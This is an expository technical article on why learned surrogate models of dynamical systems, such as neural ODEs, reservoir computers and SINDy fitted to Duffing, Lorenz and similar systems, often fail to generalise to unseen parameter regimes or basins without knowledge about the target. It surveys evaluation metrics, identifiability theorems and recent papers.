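# Generalising learned models of dynamical systems to unseen parameter regimes, and why knowledge of the target is usually needed

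## Learned surrogates, parameters and regimes

A learned surrogate is a model that predicts how a physical system evolves, in place of the system's equations or simulator. Researchers build one by fitting a flexible function, usually a neural network, to trajectories, which are records of the system's state over time taken from measurements or a conventional simulation. A surrogate is useful when the equations are unknown or take too long to solve.

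Users often want predictions for conditions missing from the training data, such as a viscosity nobody has simulated or the onset of a seizure when all the recordings come from healthy tissue. Whether a surrogate can provide them depends on how these conditions, called the target, differ from the training conditions. Dynamical systems theory has exact terms for such differences, and two small systems are enough to introduce them.

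### The Duffing and Lorenz systems

The state of a system is the list of numbers that determines its future. For an oscillating mass, these are its position and velocity. A vector field assigns to every possible state its rate of change, like an arrow at each point of a map. Following the arrows from a starting state traces out a trajectory. The flow gives the state that the system reaches from any starting state after a given length of time. Knowing the vector field everywhere is enough to compute the flow, but a single trajectory reveals the field only along one curve.

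The unforced Duffing system describes a mass with position x and velocity y that moves under friction and a nonlinear elastic force:

x' = y
y' = ay − bx − cx³

Here a, b and c are control parameters, which stay fixed during a run and change the vector field when they are changed. Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, set a = −1/2, b = −1 and c = 1/10. With these values the force pushes the mass away from the centre when it is close and pulls it back when it is far away. The mass can rest only where y = 0 and x(b + cx²) = 0, which gives x = 0 and x = ±√(−b/c), or about ±3.16.

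We can tell which of these resting points are stable from the energy, E = y²/2 − x²/2 + x⁴/40. Along any trajectory E changes at the rate −y²/2, so the mass loses energy whenever it moves. Plotted against x at y = 0, E has two valleys, with floors at x = ±3.16, where E = −2.5, and a ridge between them at x = 0, where E = 0. Once E drops below zero, the mass can no longer cross the ridge, and it spirals down to the floor of the valley it is in.

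Each valley floor is an attractor, a set of states to which nearby trajectories converge. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction. A system with two or more attractors at the same parameter values, like this one, is multistable. An attractor can be a single point, a closed cycle (as in a neuron that fires regularly) or a chaotic set on which the motion never repeats.

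When b rises from −1 to a positive number, −b/c becomes negative, the two outer resting points vanish, and the centre becomes the only attractor. Such a change in the kind or number of attractors as a control parameter varies is called a bifurcation. In the Duffing system, it happens at b = 0.

The Lorenz-63 system is a three-variable model of convection in the atmosphere, which Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

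x' = σ(y − x)
y' = x(ρ − z) − y
z' = xy − βz

The usual choice is σ = 10 and β = 8/3, with ρ, which measures how strongly heating drives the fluid, as the control parameter. Below ρ = 1, every trajectory settles at the origin, which means no convection. Above it, two new stable points appear at x = y = ±√(β(ρ − 1)), z = ρ − 1, which represent steady convection in one direction or the other. They move outward as ρ grows, from x = ±4.9 at ρ = 10 to x = ±7.1 at ρ = 20, but remain stable over this range. *History-Dependent Dynamical Invariants in the Lorenz System* (2025) gives the value at which they lose stability as ρ = σ(σ + β + 3)/(σ − β − 1), or about 24.74. At ρ = 28, the textbook setting, trajectories on the butterfly-shaped Lorenz attractor circle one point and then the other in an irregular sequence.

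According to *Kneadings, Symbolic Dynamics and Painting Lorenz Chaos* (2012), the chaotic attractor of the Lorenz system exists from ρ ≈ 24.06 and coexists with the two stable points until they lose stability near 24.74. Between about 13.92 and 24.06, trajectories can wander chaotically for a while before they settle. The common statement that the system turns chaotic near 24.74 is therefore a slight simplification, since that is the value above which trajectories can no longer settle.

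### What the models learn

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a network that takes a state and returns its rate of change. It therefore represents the vector field, which a numerical solver integrates to produce trajectories. A recurrent network instead approximates the flow over one fixed time step. It computes the next state from the current one, then takes that output as its next input.

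A reservoir computer is a recurrent network with fixed, random internal connections. Training fits only a linear readout, which converts the network's activity into the next observation. To start a forecast, the user feeds the reservoir a short series of observations so that its internal state synchronises with the system.

Neural operators model systems that are governed by partial differential equations and whose state is a field, such as the velocity at every point of a fluid. They learn the map from the field at one time to the field at later times. The Fourier neural operator, a common design, performs part of this computation on spatial frequencies.

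None of these designs includes control parameters by default. The builder can supply the parameter values as an input, or have a second network infer a context vector, a short list of numbers, from an observed trajectory of the target. This choice matters for interpreting zero-shot results, because a zero-shot model has not been retrained on the target but may still have received the target's equation or part of an observed trajectory. Adaptation, by contrast, uses target trajectories to adjust some of the model's parameters.

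### Measures of success

The default measure is squared error, the average squared distance between predicted and true states. It works well over short horizons but fails over long ones in chaotic systems.

Lyapunov exponents are the average exponential rates at which nearby trajectories separate or approach each other, one for each dimension of the state space. For Lorenz-63 at ρ = 28, the largest is about 0.9, so a small error grows roughly like e^(0.9t). An error of one millionth in the starting state reaches size 1 after about 15 time units, and measuring that state a thousand times more precisely delays this by less than 8 time units. Once the error has grown this large, even the exact equations produce a trajectory unrelated to the true one.

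Worse, the wrong model can then have the lower squared error. A perfect copy's expected squared error is twice the variance of the states on the attractor, because its prediction and the true state are effectively two unrelated points there. A model that always predicts the average state has half that error. This is a practical problem, since Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), who argue for a dynamical-systems view of forecasting in *Position*, found that typical time-series models either diverge or flatten into a constant line when run for long.

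Papers on fields mostly report relative L2 error, ‖û − u‖/‖u‖, where û is the prediction, u the truth, and ‖·‖ the square root of the summed squares. A perfect forecast scores 0, and predicting zero everywhere scores 1. Dividing by the size of the truth makes different systems roughly comparable, but the error means little unless the paper also states how far ahead the model is forecasting. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories*, compared models of Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of a viscous fluid that forms shocks. At viscosities from the training set, a model that steps forward from a window of past states had an error of 0.9% after one step, while their own model had 4.5%. After 50 steps, the errors were 63% for the stepping model and 18% for theirs.

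For long runs, it is better to test whether the surrogate visits the same states as often as the true system does. A long trajectory defines a distribution, the share of time it spends in each part of the state space. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that mass must move to turn one into the other. It does not depend on when the trajectory visits each place, so chaotic divergence between the two trajectories does not by itself increase it. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) uses a "sliced" version, which projects both distributions onto random directions and averages the one-dimensional distances. These statistics need long simulations. According to Durstewitz and colleagues, the usual length is at least 1,000 steps, and often 10,000, after removing the initial stretch in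 which the system is still settling.

One can also compare the attractors themselves. The signs of the Lyapunov exponents tell the main kinds apart: all are negative at a stable point, the largest is zero on a stable cycle, and at least one is positive in chaos. Göring and colleagues count a starting state as correctly reconstructed if three conditions hold:

- all exponents of the model and the true system agree in sign;
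- the largest exponents agree within a tolerance;
- the sets on which the two trajectories end lie close together in the state space.

Their topological error is the share of starting states that fail. Missing an attractor increases this error in proportion to the volume of the attractor's basin. In the Duffing system the two basins are mirror images, so a model with only one attractor fails on half of any symmetric test region. Norton and colleagues use a simpler measure, the fraction of test trajectories for which the model predicts the right attractor. Random guessing would score one half on this measure in the Duffing system.

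These measures can disagree sharply, even with no change of regime. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained neural ODEs on 10,000 points of the Lorenz attractor at ρ = 28. A plain feedforward network had an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points, but its long trajectories left the butterfly-shaped attractor, and the Wasserstein distance to the true distribution was 19.0. Training it to match the derivatives of the one-step map as well, which govern how neighbouring states separate, reduced the distance to 0.68. A second architecture, trained without the derivatives, had a distance of only 1.4, but its Lyapunov exponents were as inaccurate as those of the feedforward network trained the same way. A low one-step error is therefore weak evidence about long-run behaviour even in the training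 regime, let alone outside it.

### Six kinds of test

Authors use "generalisation" and "out-of-distribution" for tests that differ greatly in difficulty. The list below runs roughly from easy to hard, with examples from the two systems above. The Lorenz-63 examples assume that training covered ρ = 5 and ρ = 10.

1. New starting states in a seen basin: a Duffing mass released from another place in the valley that the training data covered.
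2. Parameters between training values: Lorenz-63 at ρ = 7.
3. Parameters outside the range, with the same kind of behaviour: ρ = 12, where the two stable points lie further out but are still stable points.
4. An unseen basin: the other Duffing valley.
5. Parameters beyond a bifurcation: ρ = 28.
6. Equations with a new term: a Duffing mass that also receives a periodic push.

Chen and colleagues ran the first three on a single system, which makes the results easy to compare. They used the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, which model waves in excitable tissue such as nerve, and varied two parameters, a stimulus k and a recovery rate β. They trained the model on nine pairs of values. At prediction time, the model also received a separate trajectory from the target and inferred a two-number context vector from it. The mean relative L2 error after 50 steps was 2.5% for new starting states at the trained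 pairs, 3.1% for four new pairs inside the training range, and 5.5% for twelve pairs outside it. Outside the range, the spread also rose from 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, so some of those forecasts were far worse than the average suggests.

Durstewitz and colleagues report that the best current methods can usually reconstruct a whole attractor from a short snippet of a trajectory with a new starting state, provided that state lies in the same basin of attraction as the training data.

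Results outside the training range vary more, and depend on the direction of the parameter change as well as its size. In *Fast Surrogate Modeling of Excitable and Oscillatory FitzHugh-Nagumo Dynamics* (2026), raising both diffusion coefficients 50 to 60% above the training range multiplied a Fourier neural operator's error about fifty-fold, to 3.4%, while moving the time-scale parameter outside its range left the error in the same variable slightly below its usual level. Some tests change more than the parameter. In *Efficient Generative Transformer Operators For Million-Point PDEs* (2025), a fluid model trained on viscosities between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ was applied without retraining to viscosities ten times lower, and its relative error rose from 0.12 to 0.34. The target flows were more turbulent and also began from different initial states, so the increase cannot be attributed to viscosity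 alone.

In all the tests so far, the target behaves much like something in the training data. Chen and colleagues list bifurcating dynamics among the cases they did not explore. When the target lies in an unseen basin, it no longer resembles the training data, even though the equation and its parameters are the same. Göring and colleagues trained three widely used types of model, 50 times each, on four trajectories from one basin of a Duffing system. The models reproduced the training trajectories but failed to generalise to the other attractor. Norton and colleagues trained a reservoir computer on ten trajectories from one basin. Given the first ten observations of each test trajectory, it located the second stable point and predicted most of its basin correctly. Göring and colleagues also prove that, for an unrestricted class of vector fields, a perfect fit in one basin does not determine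 the dynamics in the others. The reservoir computer's success must therefore depend partly on the method as well as on the data.

In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) tested extrapolation beyond a bifurcation. They trained neural ODEs on Lorenz-63 where it has two stable points, then extrapolated the learned context to higher values of ρ without any target trajectories. A standard version failed at the transition near ρ = 24.74, but a version that forced the parameter to act on few parts of the model reproduced the true dynamics well past it. They scored both by the Wasserstein distance between true and predicted bifurcation diagrams, which show the long-run states at each value of ρ. Squared error would have been useless on the chaotic side. The forecast is less surprising if the training data included values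 above ρ ≈ 13.92, where trajectories can already contain stretches of chaotic motion.

Tests with a new term usually involve a new combination of familiar terms. Serrano, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting*, trained models on pure advection, in which a flow carries a substance along, and on pure diffusion, in which the substance spreads out. They then tested the models on both processes at once, giving each model 16 snapshots of the target. A Fourier neural operator had a relative error of 0.32. Their method, which searches for a combination of already learned operators that fits the snapshots, had an error of 0.015. Its error was higher, at 0.052, on pure advection at speeds up to three times the training maximum. A new combination (the sixth test) can therefore be easier than a larger coefficient (the third) when each process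 is in the training data and the two add together.

Zhu, Raccuglia and Brenner (2025), in *Generalizing PDE Emulation with Equation-Aware Neural Operators*, gave their models the equation itself instead of observations. The models take the current field and the coefficients of seven possible terms. After training on four other equations, all four versions of the model gave stable and accurate forecasts for Burgers' equation, which combines nonlinear advection and diffusion. Both terms appeared in the training equations, but none consisted of just those two. A user has to know the target's full equation, and the model has no input for a term outside the seven.

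## Why data from one regime do not determine the dynamics in another

When a surrogate fails on a new regime, the cause may be ordinary, such as too little data or too small a network. A short argument shows that better data and training would not always help. It has three premises:

1. Training trajectories reveal the vector field only at the states and parameter values they visit.
2. The model class contains many vector fields that agree at all those places and differ at the target.
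3. Fit to the training data is the only ground for choosing among them.

If all three premises hold, a surrogate can predict the target correctly only by luck. Whether the second holds depends on what the user is willing to assume about the system. The third is never quite true, since every architecture and training method is biased towards some fields over others.

### Three values of one parameter

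Consider the equation

x' = px − x³

For positive p it has an unstable resting point at 0 and stable ones at ±√p. Suppose someone observes the system perfectly at p = 1, 2 and 3, and so knows the rate of change at every x without noise. No real data set is this good. Now compare a rival equation:

x' = px − x³ − (p − 1)(p − 2)(p − 3)x

At each of the three training values, one bracket is zero, so the two equations are identical there. At p = 4 the product of the brackets is 6, and the rival becomes x' = −2x − x³. All its trajectories decay to a stable point at 0, whereas the true system has two stable points, at +2 and −2.

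By replacing the final x in the extra term with another function of x, we can produce any vector field we like at p = 4. The data don't determine the dynamics between the training points either. If we multiply the extra term by 10, the rival at p = 1.5 becomes x' = −2.25x − x³, which again has only one resting point. Interpolation therefore also relies on the assumption that the field changes slowly with the parameter. A fourth training value at p = 4 would eliminate these rivals, but including a further factor (p − 4) in the extra term would create new ones that fit all four training values.

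Knowing that p enters linearly rules them all out. The equation then has the form x' = p·g(x) + h(x), and two training values of p are enough to determine g and h. Subtracting the field at p = 1 from the field at p = 2 gives g(x) = x, and h(x) = −x³ follows. The rival is excluded because it is cubic in p.

The linear formula predicts the field at p = 3, so the third training value can serve as a check. Passing this check does not prove linearity, because data from the rival system would also pass, and the linear forecast for that system at p = 4 would be wrong. Support for linearity has to come from outside the data, for example from knowing that p multiplies one particular term. In the Lorenz-63 equations, for instance, ρ appears only in the product ρx.

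### Smooth dependence on the parameter

One might object that three isolated values of p make the problem artificially hard. If training covered every p from 0 to 3 and the field depended smoothly on p, a surprise just beyond 3 would seem unlikely.

Adding the term −0.00001(p/3)²⁰x to the true equation changes little between p = 0 and p = 3, where the term is at most 0.00001x in size and moves the stable points by at most about three millionths. At p = 5 the term is only −0.27x, and the modified equation has stable points at ±2.17 instead of ±2.24, which most users would count as a successful test. But at p = 6 the term is about −10.5x. The modified equation's two stable points have by then merged at 0, near p = 5.83, leaving a single one, while those of the true system have moved out to ±2.45.

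If smoothness means only that all derivatives exist, even exact data for p up to 3 do not determine the dynamics beyond 3, because a term can be zero up to that point and then grow like e^(−1/(p − 3)). Analytic functions meet a stronger condition, since they equal a power series near every point, and their exact values on an interval determine them everywhere.

Measurement error removes this advantage. *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation* (Trefethen, 2019) proves that if we know an analytic function on a set only to within some error, however small, its value at a point outside the set can be anything.

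A bound on the function over a wider region limits the extrapolation error. Suppose we know the coefficient of x to within 0.00001 for all p of size up to 3, including complex values, and know that its size never exceeds 12 for all p of size up to 12. Trefethen's bound then determines the coefficient at p = 6 to within about 0.015. The rival violates the second condition because its extra term reaches about 11 million at p = 12.

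This geometry is favourable compared with a long strip. In a strip of half-width 1 with data only at one end, getting three correct digits at a distance of 2π requires data accurate to about 45,000 digits. More samples cannot replace the bound. *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (2016) considers noisy, equally spaced samples on an interval and finds that, beyond a certain density, their number no longer affects the extrapolation error.

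### When a trajectory determines the equations

The example so far also assumed that the observer knows the whole vector field at each training value, whereas real data consist of trajectories. In *When Is a System Discoverable from Data?*, Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) ask when one trajectory, or a finite number of them, determines the field. They call a field discoverable in a class of functions if it has a finite set of trajectories that no other function in the class fits.

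Suppose F fits a trajectory perfectly. Then F + G fits it too, provided G is zero all along the trajectory. Shumaylov and colleagues call a set of states a set of uniqueness for a class if the only member of the class that vanishes on the set is the function that is zero everywhere. A trajectory determines the field exactly when it is a set of uniqueness. (The class must contain the sums and differences of its members.)

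For continuous functions, a set of uniqueness must be dense, meaning it comes arbitrarily close to every state. If a trajectory misses even a small ball, we can add to the field a bump that falls to zero at the ball's edge, without changing the trajectory. A dense trajectory exists only if the system is topologically transitive, meaning that for any two regions, however small, some trajectory leads from the first into the second. So a system is discoverable from a single trajectory among continuous fields if and only if it is topologically transitive.

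The paper's subtitle, "Discovery requires chaos", is a stronger claim than this theorem, because transitivity is only one ingredient of chaos. For example, a point that winds around a torus at an irrational slope comes arbitrarily close to every state on the torus, yet its motion is regular.

The Lorenz system is not transitive on its whole three-dimensional state space, because its trajectories converge to a thin attractor. It is discoverable only in a smaller class, the analytic fields. The zeros of an analytic function in d dimensions form a set of dimension at most d − 1, unless the function is zero everywhere. Any set of higher dimension is therefore a set of uniqueness, meaning that two analytic fields that agree on it agree everywhere. The Lorenz attractor has a fractal dimension of about 2.06, just above the limit of 2 for d = 3, so an exact trajectory that fills it determines the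 field everywhere, including far from the attractor.

Chaos is sufficient for unique discovery here, but Shumaylov and colleagues also give an example without it. A trajectory that spirals into a resting point crosses every straight line through that point infinitely often, and the crossings accumulate at the point. An analytic function that is zero at all the crossings must be zero along each line, and hence everywhere. Chaos is therefore not necessary for unique discovery from one trajectory when the field is analytic, although *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026) cites the theory as proof that it is.

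The same reasoning applies to the Duffing mass, which spirals down to the floor of its valley. If the field is known to be analytic, one exact trajectory would also determine the dynamics in the other valley. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Göring and colleagues on unseen basins, which concerns an unrestricted class of fields, but it is of little practical use because measurements are inexact. A polynomial can be arbitrarily close to zero over the observed part of one valley and large in the other, so adding it to the learned field can completely change the unseen basin while altering the fit by less than the measurement error.

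Noise is less damaging when the class of candidate fields is small. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that a least-squares fit approaches the true field as the noise shrinks and the observation time grows, provided that the field is a combination of finitely many known functions and the trajectory mixes rapidly over a set of uniqueness. For infinitely many functions, their proof requires regularisation, an additional rule for favouring some candidates over others.

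### The Lorenz-96 experiment

Shumaylov and colleagues tested the theory on Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with 40 variables arranged in a ring. Each variable depends on its neighbours and on a constant forcing F:

uᵢ' = (uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ₋₂)uᵢ₋₁ − uᵢ + F

They fitted equations to trajectories of 100 to 5,000 time units at each of 26 forcings between 3 and 8. Each equation had 12,341 candidate terms, which were all the products of up to three variables. They then compared the true and fitted rates of change at 300 random states, drawn from a box that extended past the trajectory by 30% of its range on each side.

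The system becomes chaotic near F = 4.2. Below that value, the fitted equations failed at the new states no matter how long the trajectory was. Above it, the error fell below the 10% threshold once the trajectory was long enough, and more strongly chaotic systems needed shorter trajectories.

This is good evidence that chaotic trajectories carry more information about unseen states. Training and test always used the same forcing, however, so it provides no evidence about unseen parameters.

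Ordinary validation would not have exposed the wrong equations either. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026), a study of how recovery of the equations changes with a system's regime, found that equations with none of the true terms can predict held-out data perfectly. More data, less noise or a better prior can help when candidate equations differ only weakly on the visited states, but no amount of data from those states can separate equations that produce identical data there. The study proposes computing an eigenvalue from the data before any fitting, as a quick check on whether the data distinguish the candidate terms.

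### Conserved quantities

If a system has a conserved quantity, such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum, no finite number of trajectories can determine its vector field, even if we consider only analytic fields. Call the quantity G and let c be its value on a single observed trajectory. The function G − c is zero along that trajectory but not everywhere else, so we can add any multiple of it to the field without affecting the fit. With three trajectories, on which G equals c₁, c₂ and c₃, we can instead add any multiple of (G − c₁)(G − c₂)(G − c₃).

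Shumaylov and colleagues saw this in the Hénon–Heiles system, an energy-conserving model of a star's motion in a galaxy. The relative error at states with other energies never fell below about 0.9, however long the trajectory was. The choice of class also mattered here, because their candidate terms went up to fourth powers and the energy is a cubic expression, so the class included rivals of the form G − c. The true equations contain no terms above second degree, and a class limited to such terms would have excluded those rivals.

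Knowing the conservation law in advance can restore uniqueness, though conservation of energy alone may not be enough. Suppose a point circles the origin at one radian per unit of time. If we observe one circle and know only that the radius never changes, the point might still move faster or slower on other circles. Shumaylov and colleagues therefore use a law with two parts: the point keeps its distance from the origin, and its speed equals that distance. Only two continuous vector fields satisfy both, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, and any single trajectory away from the origin is enough to determine which is correct. The prior knowledge here is nearly the whole equation, and the data add only the direction of rotation.

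Another version keeps only the first part of the law but requires the field's matrix of partial derivatives to be skew-symmetric, so that swapping rows and columns reverses every sign. In the plane, the only such fields are uniform drifts and rotations at one constant rate, so one observed circle would determine the field even without the conservation law. The theorem therefore establishes that prior knowledge can determine what the data leave open, but these examples give little indication of how weak that knowledge can be. Conservation laws are also used in modelling, usually to improve accuracy rather than to guarantee strict uniqueness.

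### A parameter is a conserved quantity

Since a control parameter is constant during a run, we can treat it as one more state variable, with an equation of its own:

x' = F(x, p)
p' = 0

In this enlarged system p is conserved, so the result for conserved quantities applies. If all we know is that F is analytic, no finite number of runs at fixed parameter values determines it at other values. The extra term in the worked example, with factors (p − 1), (p − 2) and (p − 3), is an example of the product construction with G = p.

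This holds even when x is chaotic. Adding ρ to the state of Lorenz-63 makes it four-dimensional, so the dimension test requires a set of dimension greater than 3. A trajectory at ρ = 28 fills a set of dimension 2.06, which lies entirely in the slice where ρ = 28. Adding (ρ − 28) times any function to the equations changes nothing in that slice, so even a model that is correct at every state for ρ = 28 is compatible with any behaviour at ρ = 20.

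Data from runs in which the parameter drifts should be more informative, because the parameter is then no longer conserved and the trajectory covers a range of its values. Beyond that range, terms like (p/3)²⁰ still pose the same difficulty.

Knowing part of the equation may not help either. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, analyse hybrid models, which combine a learned function with known terms whose coefficients are unknown. They assume unlimited, noise-free data. If all variables are observable, the data determine the complete right-hand side, but the learned function can offset any change in a known term that depends on the same variables.

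Suppose a substance whose amount is x grows at a rate f(x) and decays at a rate dx, and the data show that x' = 2x − x³. One model might have f(x) = 3x − x³ and d = 1, and another f(x) = 4x − x³ and d = 2. Their predictions are identical as long as the decay rate stays the same. If d doubles in each model, the first gives x' = x − x³, and the substance settles at 1, while the second gives x' = −x³, and the substance disappears. A hybrid model can fit everything observed in one environment and still fail to predict reliably what happens when its own parameter changes.

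### Gaps in linear systems

Linear equations are a far smaller class than analytic ones, but a single experiment may still not fully determine a linear equation. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) studies x' = Ax + Bu, where the state x has n components, the experimenter controls the input u, and the matrices A and B are unknown.

For a linear system with state matrix A and input matrix B, the visible subspace is the smallest subspace that contains the starting state and the columns of B and that A maps into itself. The trajectory never leaves this subspace. If the input varies enough, the experiment determines B and the effect of A within the visible subspace, but not the effect of A on other directions. When the system has n components and the visible subspace has k dimensions, n(n − k) parameters of A remain free, which is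 20 for n = 10 and k = 8.

Ulusarslan and colleagues tried four identification methods on simulated systems with ten components. Without noise, three of them recovered the visible part almost exactly but got the full system wrong. The fourth, a linear model trained like a neural ODE, didn't recover even the visible part exactly, apparently because it was hard to train. Another test used systems that the input alone could not fully explore, and varied the starting state. One experiment was enough to identify 27% of these systems when a quarter of the starting state's components were expected to be non-zero, and 100% when all of them were.

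Such gaps are common when most variables don't influence one another. In *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025) give a lower bound on the probability that a random linear system without inputs can't be identified from any single trajectory. For ten variables, when each possible influence is absent with probability 0.9, the bound is 91%.

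The bound is the probability that at least two variables are unaffected by any variable, including themselves. Such variables never change, so they act as fixed parameters. A single run shows only their combined effect on the rest of the system, not their separate effects. In the worked example, linearity in p was enough because p was the only parameter and the observer had data at two of its values. With more parameters, the observer also needs data in which they vary independently. Casolo and colleagues found that the inductive biases of current estimation methods did not overcome the problem.

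### Assumptions that link training and target

Machine learning researchers study a more general version of this problem, called domain generalisation, mostly for classifiers. A domain is a distribution of cases, such as the patients of one hospital. The learner has data from several source domains and must perform well on a target domain from which it has none.

In *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026), each source domain rules out the hypotheses that make too many errors on it. Without an assumption that relates the sources to the target, the source data provide no basis for choosing among the remaining hypotheses. Dwork and colleagues therefore ask only that the learner do about as well on the target as the worst remaining hypothesis. For x' = px − x³ this would guarantee nothing, because the remaining hypotheses include every possible field at p = 4.

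Dwork and colleagues prove that, for the hardest classes of hypotheses, a labelled sample from the target does not reduce the amount of source data required until the sample is large enough to learn from on its own. Adaptation to a new environment can still work well when the environments have much in common, but relying on this means assuming that they do.

Other work states the link between source and target explicitly:

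- *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) assumes that new domains come at random from the same distribution as the training domains. For a surrogate, this covers another viscosity drawn from the training range and excludes a deliberate step outside it.
- *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses causal diagrams, which encode qualitative assumptions about the mechanisms behind the data. Even with these, the source data do not always determine a predictor's error on the target, so the method assesses the worst case.
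- *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) assumes that the training domains together cover all values of the causal factors. A control parameter is a causal factor of the dynamics, so any unseen value of it breaks this assumption.

The last of these cites a proof that generalisation is impossible without such coverage, even in a simple linear setting. That proof concerns classification, where a label shows only which side of a boundary a case is on. Linearity could make generalisation possible in the worked example because the data there gave exact rates of change.

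### How the architecture fills the gap

A trained surrogate returns a prediction at p = 4 even if the data do not determine one. In that case, the architecture and the training method determine the prediction. This is clearest so far in feedforward networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z and therefore compute piecewise linear functions.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that a two-layer ReLU network approaches a linear function along every direction away from the origin. The proof assumes an extremely wide network trained by gradient descent in very small steps. In the paper's experiments, the predictions of ordinary networks also became almost linear just outside the training range, where a straight line explained over 99% of their variation. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but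 they extrapolated linear functions correctly provided the training data covered all directions from the origin.

Other architectures extrapolate differently. Networks with tanh units level off at a constant, according to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022). The polynomial networks in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022), which multiply the outputs of their layers, extrapolate as polynomials whose degree depends on the network's design.

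Suppose a network has to learn only the coefficient c(p) in x' = c(p)x − x³, from values of p between 1 and 3, and the true coefficient is c(p) = p. A ReLU network that continued the straight line would correctly put the stable points at ±2 when p = 4. A tanh network that had levelled off at 3.2 would put them at ±1.79 at p = 4 and above. If the true coefficient instead levelled off at 3.2, the tanh network would be right. Both networks could fit the training data equally well in either case.

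The ReLU network loses its advantage if it has to learn the whole field from x and p. Along a ray on which x and p both grow in proportion to t, the term px grows like t² and x³ like t³, but the network's output eventually grows only like t. Xu and colleagues conclude that successful extrapolation depends on building the right nonlinearity into the architecture or the inputs. In this example, that would mean supplying px and x³ as inputs, which leaves only a linear function to learn.

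Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference* that the theorem describes what gradient descent finds, whereas the straight pieces follow from what a ReLU network can represent. Neither argument extends automatically to smooth activations. Rocha and colleagues measured a network with one such activation, GELU, and found that it diverged in both directions, although a GELU unit is nearly linear on one side and nearly zero on the other, which suggests that the network would diverge in one direction and flatten in the other.

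They also make a stronger claim, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes a representation structurally equivalent to the mechanism behind the data. This is reasonable for exact prediction at any distance. It is too strong for approximate prediction nearby, because Trefethen's bound guarantees limited errors even when the mechanism's form is unknown.

Their work is more useful as a warning about uncertainty estimates. On a test function whose rule they knew, a model that recovered the exact rule could determine the answers to 56.3% of distant queries from the training data. Ensembles of neural networks gave confident but wrong answers to the same queries. Networks with the same architecture can agree simply because they extrapolate in the same way, although users often treat such agreement as a sign of reliability.

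## The impossibility theorem for unseen basins of attraction

Testing a model in an unseen basin isolates the problem of missing information, because only the starting state changes, not the equation or its parameters. Göring and colleagues asked when a surrogate that is perfect in some basins of a multistable system must also be correct in the others. They proved one theorem for models built from a fixed list of functions and another for unrestricted models, then tested models trained in the ordinary way. The question had received little attention. Of the 59 papers they surveyed on reconstructing dynamical systems, only three used multistable ones.

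### Basins as domains

Earlier work on learning dynamical systems mostly treated each parameter setting as a domain. Göring and colleagues instead treat each basin as a domain. Trajectories in different basins generally have different long-run statistics, so moving between basins changes the distribution of the data.

A problem is called strictly learnable if every model in the class with zero error on the training basins also has zero error on the test basins. The error can be either the topological error or a statistical error that averages the Wasserstein distance over starting states. Zero training error requires a perfect reconstruction from every starting state in the training basins, which a finite data set could never confirm. If a model that meets this condition can still fail in a test basin, so can a model fitted to a few trajectories.

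Strict learnability is all or nothing, so a problem fails whether 99% or 1% of perfect fits generalise, though a user would treat the two cases very differently. Göring and colleagues therefore also define a learnability distribution. This is the distribution of error on the test basins for parameter settings drawn at random, uniformly by volume, from all those that fit the training basins perfectly. The more of the distribution lies at zero error, the more learnable the problem is.

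This distribution is hard to use directly, partly because it depends on how the network represents its functions. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged, so each function corresponds to an unlimited range of parameter settings. Volume is therefore well defined only if we limit the size of the weights. Training also doesn't sample the perfect fits with equal probability, so the results of repeated training runs depend on the training method as well as on the range of possible fits.

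### How SINDy selects terms

The positive theorem concerns models that choose their terms from a fixed list, called a library. The best-known method of this kind is sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, developed from the observation that most physical equations contain only a few terms. For the Duffing system it would work as follows:

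1. Record x and y at many times, and measure or estimate their rates of change.
2. Compute every candidate function, such as 1, x, y, x², xy, y² and x³, at each recorded state.
3. Use least squares to find the combination of candidates that best reproduces each rate of change.
4. Set all coefficients smaller than a chosen threshold to zero.
5. Fit the remaining candidates again, and repeat the last two steps until the selection stops changing.

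Brunton and colleagues tried this on Lorenz-63 at ρ = 28 with more than 50 candidate terms for each equation. SINDy selected the correct ones, seven in all, and estimated their coefficients to within 0.03%.

According to *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026), setting the threshold too high removes essential parts of the dynamics. The cubic coefficient in the Duffing equation is −0.1, so a threshold of 0.2 would delete the cubic term even with perfect data. Göring and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01.

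### One trajectory can be enough

Göring and colleagues prove that the problem is strictly learnable under two conditions:

- the library contains every term of the true vector field;
- at least one training trajectory does not solve an algebraic equation in the library functions, which means that no combination of these functions is zero all along the trajectory, except the one with all coefficients zero.

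A single trajectory from one basin then determines the field in every other basin, by the uniqueness argument from the previous section. If two different fits both matched the trajectory, their difference would be a combination of library functions that is zero all along it, which the second condition rules out. The result does not depend on sparsity, which is useful mainly when the data are noisy.

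Users can check the second condition before fitting anything. For each pair of library functions, they sum the product over all data points, then put the sums in a matrix. If the matrix is singular, the trajectory fails the condition.

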